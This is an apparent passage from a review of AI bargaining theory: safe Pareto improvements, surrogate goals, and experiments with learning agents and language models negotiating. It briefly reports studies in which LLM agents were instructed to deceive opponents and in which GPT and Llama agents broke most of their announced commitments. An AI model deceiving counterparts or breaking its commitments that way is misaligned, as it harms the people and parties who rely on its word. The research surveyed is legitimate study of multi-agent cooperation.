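Oesterheld and colleagues point out that Bob doesn't need to assess his bargaining position to use a surrogate goal. If he instead paid Alice a fixed sum to leave him alone, he would have to estimate how much she could otherwise get from him. The surrogate goal leaves her chances of driving him out of the market unchanged and removes only the harm from a threat she carries out.

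A player that can commit alone might prefer the commitment that is best for itself. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that other players may retaliate against a commitment that forces an unfair payoff on them, as people do when they reject small offers in the ultimatum game. These other players would benefit from a reputation for accepting safe improvements.

### Would the players play both games alike?

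The assumption about isomorphic games is the more doubtful of the two. Names and context can make one agreement a focal point, and a replacement game may not preserve them. In the running example, (60, 40) might no longer stand out after the payoffs change. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that any context that matters belongs in the description of the game. The assumption then applies only if the replacement keeps that context.

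They also show that their two assumptions are consistent by describing players who satisfy both. Each player has a book that lists one recommended option for every group of isomorphic games. The players remove the dominated options and then follow the book. Real bargainers may not satisfy the assumptions. Roth and Malouf's lottery-ticket games were isomorphic regardless of the prizes, yet players who knew both prizes took their sizes into account.

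A player who believes in equal gains has a principled reason to do the same. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an improvement with payments for a lopsided version of Chicken, in which player 1 gets 6 instead of 5 if it wins and nobody can concede. Their token game turns player 1's payoffs into 0.8v + 1.2 and leaves player 2's alone. The gains below are measured from the crash:

| Outcome | Original payoffs | Original gains | New payoffs | New gains |
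|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | 0, 0 | −6, −9 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves | 6, 1 | 15, 10 | 6, 1 | 12, 10 |
| Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 10, 14 | 2, 5 | 8, 14 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 12, 12 | 3.6, 3 | 9.6, 12 |

In the original game, two players who believe in equal gains would both swerve. In the new one, only the crash gives equal gains. If they choose the outcome where the smaller gain is largest, player 1 dares and player 2 swerves, because 10 is more than 9.6. The supposed improvement then makes player 2 worse off, since it gets 1 instead of 3.

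Players who use the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution wouldn't change their choice, because those solutions are scale invariant. But the assumption that people play isomorphic games alike is a kind of scale invariance, one of the axioms the players dispute. An egalitarian player 2 should therefore accept only improvements that multiply both players' payoffs by the same number. Chicken with Concede meets this condition because it halves both players' payoffs.

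### Choosing among improvements

Players usually have more than one improvement to choose from. In Chicken with Concede, they could add 1 to every payoff instead of replacing each payoff v with 0.5v + 2.5. They could also add 2 to all of player 1's payoffs and nothing to player 2's, or the reverse. All of these are safe, and none gives a combined payoff above 8.

A player 1 that is sure of winning would most like to add 2 to its own payoffs. Even if the players rule out such one-sided improvements, they may disagree about the other two because they have different expectations:

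| What would have happened | Player 1's gain from 0.5v + 2.5 | Player 1's gain from v + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 wins | 0 | 1 |
| Player 2 wins | 2 | 1 |
| Both swerve | 1 | 1 |
| Both dare | 7 | 1 |

Player 1 prefers v + 1 if it is sure of winning and 0.5v + 2.5 if it fears a crash. Choosing between the two is itself a bargaining problem, with the original game as the disagreement point. The players can settle it with the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky or egalitarian solution, though they may again disagree over which to use. But if they fail to agree, they lose only the improvement, so less is at stake than in the original dispute.

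Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured this conflict in their random games by assuming that each player considers all remaining outcomes equally likely. With token games and payments, both players could gain but preferred different improvements in 8.4% of all games. In those games, a player got on average 9% of its largest possible gain under the other's favourite improvement, and 62% under the Nash solution. When representatives were given new goals, without payments, the conflicts were milder, with averages of 46% and 82%.

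They found similar results for the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions. But they averaged over both players, so the average could stay the same even if switching solutions made one player much better off and the other much worse off. They also assumed that each player knows what every improvement is worth to the other. Real players have private expectations and can misstate them, for example by claiming to be sure of winning.

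### Bargaining positions and renegotiation

Once the players have agreed on an isomorphic replacement, neither has a new reason to bargain harder, because every threshold stays the same. But the prospect of such an agreement could still change their earlier decisions. A player that knows it will lose 2 instead of 9 in a crash has less reason to avoid getting into the dispute. It may also refuse to sign until the other side accepts its favourite improvement.

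The players also have to agree before they make other commitments. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that people may well choose dominated options if they can still make credible commitments. For example, cooperating is strictly dominated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but two copies of McAfee's program both cooperate. The replacement therefore has to be the last binding step before play. It also has to bind both sides together, since a country that unilaterally told its commission to raise no army would invite an invasion. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that programs can support a safe improvement in equilibrium by adopting it only if the other side does, provided that each player would have got at least what it can guarantee itself without the improvement.

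Renegotiation can help in the demand game, where isomorphic replacements can't, because it changes only what happens when the players' demands clash. But it also makes insisting on a demand safer, so each player needs to be certain that the other won't respond by bargaining harder. An isomorphic replacement can work without such beliefs, but only if the players treat two different games alike.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2025 paper describes a method similar to renegotiation for players who can credibly reveal what they would have done by default. The players commit to a better outcome for each default they might reveal. An improvement then exists whenever an inefficient outcome remains after removing the dominated options, so the clash in the demand game guarantees one. But as with renegotiation, each player must prove what it would otherwise have demanded, which is much easier for a program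 than for a government.

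## Experiments with learning agents and language models

Stastny and colleagues (2021) trained software agents to follow different ideas of fairness, then paired them to see whether they would reach a deal. Most later experiments have used games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the players agree on what cooperation would look like, so these experiments provide little evidence about agents that want to cooperate on different terms.

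### Agents trained towards different welfare functions

Stastny and colleagues used four repeated games. In two of them, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, there is only one obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, a red player and a blue player move around a grid picking up red and blue coins. A player gains 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. The players therefore do best jointly when each picks up only coins of its own colour.

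The other two games are bargaining problems in which the players' positions differ. One is a repeated version of the concert game, in which Bach has the higher total payoff and Stravinsky gives both players equal payoffs. The other is a modified Coin Game with a shared coin, which the players must step on together to pick up, and a private coin, which only the player of the same colour can pick up. Always taking the shared coin gives the highest total payoff but benefits one player more. In a more equal arrangement, the disadvantaged player sometimes takes its private coin and the other doesn't retaliate.

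Some agents learned by a form of tit-for-tat based on a welfare function. The algorithm computes how both players should act to maximise that function, plays its own part, and punishes a partner that deviates. The two welfare functions used were the total payoff and the total payoff minus a penalty for inequality. Other agents used LOLA, an algorithm with no explicit welfare function. When a LOLA agent adjusts its behaviour, it accounts for how the change will affect what its partner learns next.

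Agents that learn together can settle on a shared convention, so the researchers also paired agents from separate training runs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the original Coin Game, these pairs typically cooperated. In the two bargaining problems, pairs with the same welfare function did slightly worse than agents trained together, and pairs with different welfare functions did much worse.

The researchers scored each pair from 0, for a complete failure to cooperate, to 1, for the best possible result under one of the welfare functions. In the modified Coin Game, two tit-for-tat agents that both maximised the total scored 0.82. The score fell to 0.12 when one of them was paired with an agent whose welfare function also accounted for inequality. This was partly because the tit-for-tat agents wrongly treated some of their partners' moves as defection and punished them, even though the partners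 were following an impartial welfare function.

In the concert game, some pairs of LOLA agents learned to attend one concert and some learned to attend the other, so agents from different pairs often failed to meet, even though no one had given them different welfare functions. In the modified Coin Game, however, LOLA mostly produced roughly equal outcomes. The researchers labelled the agents that came slightly closer to the highest total payoff "utilitarian", and saw little extra failure when they paired these with the rest. They also discarded some tit-for-tat agents that were supposed to maximise the total payoff in the concert game but had learned the equal outcome. The experiments therefore show that conflicting welfare functions can ruin cooperation, but not how often separate developers would produce agents with conflicting welfare functions.

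### Agents that can switch norms

Stastny and colleagues then gave the tit-for-tat agents a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. Each agent starts with one function from its set and draws again if its partner appears to be following a different acceptable function. It punishes its partner only for moves that no function in the set explains. The researchers call policies that can change norms this way *norm-adaptive*.

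Letting agents accept more than one welfare function helped a great deal. In the modified Coin Game, the agent that maximised the total payoff scored 0.69 with a partner that accepted either welfare function, compared with 0.12 with a partner that insisted on the other one. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents accepted no welfare function in common.

But a flexible agent, like a player with a long list of acceptable solutions, gives its partner a reason to be inflexible. Even players who accept the same solutions can compete over how often to try each one. Suppose both players in the running example accept the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions and draw again after every mismatch. If each draws both solutions equally often, they match after two rounds on average, and each solution is equally likely. If player 1 instead draws Kalai–Smorodinsky 90% of the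 time while player 2 still draws evenly, they match just as quickly, but 90% of their agreements are Kalai–Smorodinsky. Player 2 has the same reason to favour the egalitarian solution. If both draw their preferred solution 90% of the time, they need 5.6 rounds on average, and each solution is equally likely.

Stastny and colleagues also derive a limit on how well two agents can do when each plays its part of an equilibrium under its own welfare function. If player 2 plays its part of an equilibrium at the egalitarian agreement, player 1 can't get more than 42.9 whatever it does, because otherwise it would have a reason to leave the equilibrium. By the same argument, if player 1 plays its part of a Kalai–Smorodinsky equilibrium, player 2 can't get more than 33.3. So when these two agents meet, they can get at most (42.9, 33.3), which is also the Pareto meet minimum for the three solutions.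 An agent that tries to do better with a wider range of partners has to give up being in equilibrium, which makes it exploitable.

Without some way to coordinate, agents can do much worse than this limit. Each may treat the other's first unexpected move as a violation and punish it forever. Stastny and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, agents that behave this way can still be optimal for their own welfare functions.

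### Learning to make commitments

In those experiments, the two agents could not make binding agreements. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) adds them. In each round, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees the others' proposals, and decides whether to commit. If all commit, they must carry out their proposals. Otherwise, each acts freely. The agents learn what to propose, when to commit, and what to do without an agreement.

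In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned to propose and commit to mutual cooperation, and to defect if they had no agreement. Agents that learned independently, without commitments, ended up defecting, and so did agents that could offer each other payments. An adaptation for larger groups also worked well in a game where up to ten players could contribute to a common fund, and the players agreed more than 99% of the time.

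Another of their games does contain a conflict over efficient outcomes. If one player gives way, it loses 1 and the other gains 2, and otherwise both get 0. Neither player wants to give way in a single round, but if they take turns over 16 rounds, each gains 8 in total. The agents learned to take turns once they could commit to several rounds at a time. Each would still prefer the other to give way more often, but because their positions are the same, all three bargaining solutions recommend equal shares.

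The training method doesn't favour any particular solution in a lopsided game. Zhu and colleagues penalise proposals that leave either player worse off than without an agreement, but in the running example the Kalai–Smorodinsky, Nash and egalitarian agreements would all avoid that penalty. The agents also learned together, so the experiments don't show what happens when agents with established ideas of fairness meet for the first time.

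### Language models that read each other's strategies

Language models can make program games practical because they can write programs and interpret other programs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), for example, uses them to work out what an opponent's code does without requiring a formal proof.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models could understand strategic code. The models had to predict whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% after they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. This is easier than predicting how a program will respond to another program that is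 reading it.

Agents based on the language model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, and could revise them over ten rounds after seeing their opponent's previous code. Some agents were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents didn't substantially outscore their opponents. In a simulation where successful types became more common, the agents told only to maximise their payoff took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting mix.

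The agents had different goals, but they did not have to choose between competing efficient agreements in either game. Stastny and colleagues used this same Coin Game as an example of a game without that problem.

In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) has players write their strategies in ordinary language. One player, the dictator, can share a sum equally or take all of it. A language model reads both players' strategies and decides which choice the dictator's strategy implies. With a sum of 60 and the payoff formula Glass uses, sharing lowers the dictator's payoff by 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43. Every pair of strategies plays in both roles, so the full game is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player gives up little by cooperating compared with what the other player gains.

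Two of the nine strategies nevertheless had conflicting norms. "Cooperation coalition" takes from anyone who is generous to exploiters, because such generosity makes exploitation worthwhile. "Chivalry" treats each recipient as that recipient would treat someone who always shares. Cooperation coalition would take from someone who always shares, so Chivalry takes from Cooperation coalition, which also takes from Chivalry. With a sum of 60, each gets 4.11 over the two roles instead of the 6.87 it would get if they shared.

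Here, two reasonable norms do produce a bad outcome between agents that can read each other. But the two strategies differ in how they treat third parties, not in how they divide a gain between themselves. Each could make an exception for the other, and both would gain if both did. In the running example, by contrast, a player can end the dispute only by accepting a smaller share than it thinks is fair.

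### Contracts and broken promises

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of getting six language models to cooperate in four games: repeating the games, giving players a reputation, letting them delegate to a mediator, and letting them sign contracts that required payments depending on what they did. Without any of these, all the models defected. Contracts and mediators worked best among capable models. Cooperation based on repetition fell sharply when partners changed.

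All four games are social dilemmas. Contracts give the players something to bargain over, because payments can divide the gains in many ways. In the trust game, for example, the players get 4 each without trust and 10 each if both cooperate. With payments, any division of the total of 20 that gives both at least 4 would be an improvement. However, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all recommend 10 each. Tewolde and colleagues prove that each mechanism can support any outcome that is better for everyone than an equilibrium of the original game, but this does not determine which improvement the players will choose.

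In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), language models negotiate over which tiles each will cover for the other on a game board. They have eight turns to agree, and they play without a contract if they fail. Another model turns any agreement into a structured contract, which the game enforces automatically. This comes close to a test of competing bargaining solutions, because the agents choose the terms themselves. Researchers could make it such a test by giving each agent a different idea of fairness and making their positions unequal.

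Enforcement matters because models often don't keep promises voluntarily. *When Agents Lie* (2026) measured how often groups of identical agents broke their announced commitments. In a public goods game, GPT agents broke 97% of their commitments in the first round and 5% in the tenth. In the El Farol game, where a bar is worth visiting only if not too many others go, GPT agents broke about half on average and Llama agents broke nearly all. Since the rates differ so much between games, a model's record in one game is a poor guide to whether it will stick to an announced demand in another.

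Renegotiation can rescue players from incompatible demands, but it can also weaken commitments meant to protect one of them. For example, a contract may be meant to prevent hold-up, which occurs when one party has to invest first and the other then uses this to demand a better price. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that options didn't solve this problem when the parties could renegotiate them.

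### The norms that models already have

Language models may disagree about fairness even if nobody gives them a bargaining solution. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reviews several studies in which models rejected low offers in the ultimatum game unless instructed to act as purely rational maximisers. The strength of this tendency varies by model and prompt. Two developers could therefore create a normative disagreement between their agents just by wording their instructions differently.

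Models also sometimes use a crude form of equality. In the negotiations studied in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), both agents asked for the same quantity of a shared resource in 12.5% of rounds, and nearly half of those rounds had inefficient outcomes. The agents needed different resources for their projects, so both could have done better with unequal quantities. The egalitarian solution picks only efficient agreements, so it would have ruled out the inefficient outcomes.

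Other developers deliberately build in one solution. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) describes a system designed to propose the Nash solution. Testing how well it recovers that solution can't show how it would perform against a system designed to propose a different one.

*Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) tests language models in a game where players can prefer different efficient outcomes. It modifies the board game Diplomacy to reward players for demilitarising. On one small board, two players have access to the same neutral province, and the paper proves that there are two efficient equilibria, each giving the province to a different player. Researchers could test whether the models can agree on one, though the proof covers only that board.

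*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studies a supply-chain negotiation in which the buyer knows more about demand than the seller. The experiment included 2,160 negotiations with nine models and varied whether demand was high or low, who made the first offer, and how patient the players were. It tests how private information affects the players' conflict over how to divide the gains. But it compares the models with a single equilibrium and doesn't assign the two sides different bargaining solutions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that more capable AI may not solve bargaining failures caused by private information, because these failures result from the players' incentives.

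### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could treat a harmless surrogate threat like an ordinary one. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary and a surrogate version of the same threat. For example, a fraudulent company threatens a restaurant owner with damaging rumours in the ordinary version and threatens to burn its own money in the surrogate version. The model should give in equally often to both.

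Simply explaining the surrogate goal in the prompt worked poorly, while training GPT-3.5 on examples worked best. A three-step method did nearly as well. A model first checks whether a message contains a surrogate threat, then rewrites it as the corresponding ordinary threat, and finally responds to the rewritten version. Each step takes place in a separate conversation, so the model that responds sees only the ordinary threat, not the harmless one that was actually made. This addresses the worry that players may treat two equivalent games differently, since a model that saw the harmless threat might be less likely to give in.

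The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the model's probability of intervening by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the models trained on examples.

The experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3, which newer models have long since surpassed. Some of them tended never to give in to threats, so the researchers adjusted the prompt to get a mix of responses. The scenario involved a conflict over who should yield, but it fixed the threat in advance, and the model could only give in or refuse. The experiments therefore don't test whether a threatener would find the surrogate goal credible and switch to the harmless threat, or how two agents would choose between fair divisions.

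### What a test should vary

A developer who wants to know how a bargaining rule will perform should vary the counterpart's solution, its model of the facts, and the form of commitment. The studies varied them as follows:

| Study | Conflict over efficient outcomes? | Counterpart's solution | Model of the facts | Form of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stastny and colleagues | Yes, in two of four games | Varied | Same for both | No binding commitments |
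| Zhu and colleagues | Only with equal positions | Not varied | Not varied | Varied |
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | No | Varied goals, not solutions | Not varied | Programs only |
| Glass | No | Varied norms about third parties | Not varied | Readable strategies only |
| Tewolde and colleagues | No | Not varied | Not varied | Varied |
| *When LLM Agents Negotiate* | Yes | Not varied | Varied private information | Not varied |
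| Oesterheld and colleagues | Yes, but against a fixed threat | Not varied | Not varied | Not varied |

None of these experiments varied all three of the agents' solutions, beliefs and commitments, but a test of manageable size could do so using the running example. Each agent could use one of the three solutions, believe or disbelieve in player 1's outside offer, and commit to a fixed demand, to a demand with a fallback, or to agreeing on the facts first. That makes 18 versions of each player and 324 pairings. Six runs of each pairing would take 1,944 negotiations, fewer than *When LLM Agents Negotiate* used.

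The results should include each player's payoff as well as the total, because the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky agreements in the running example both total 100. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that similar totals can also come from very different behaviour. Language models accepted most offers, while agents based on Bayesian statistics often refused them.

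In theory, two Nash players who disagree about the outside offer should clash if they commit to fixed demands, but reach a deal if they first agree on the facts. A Kalai–Smorodinsky player and an egalitarian player should clash even if they agree on the facts, and only a fallback should save part of their gain. Pairing each agent with a separately trained partner that uses the same solution and has the same beliefs would show how many failures have other causes.
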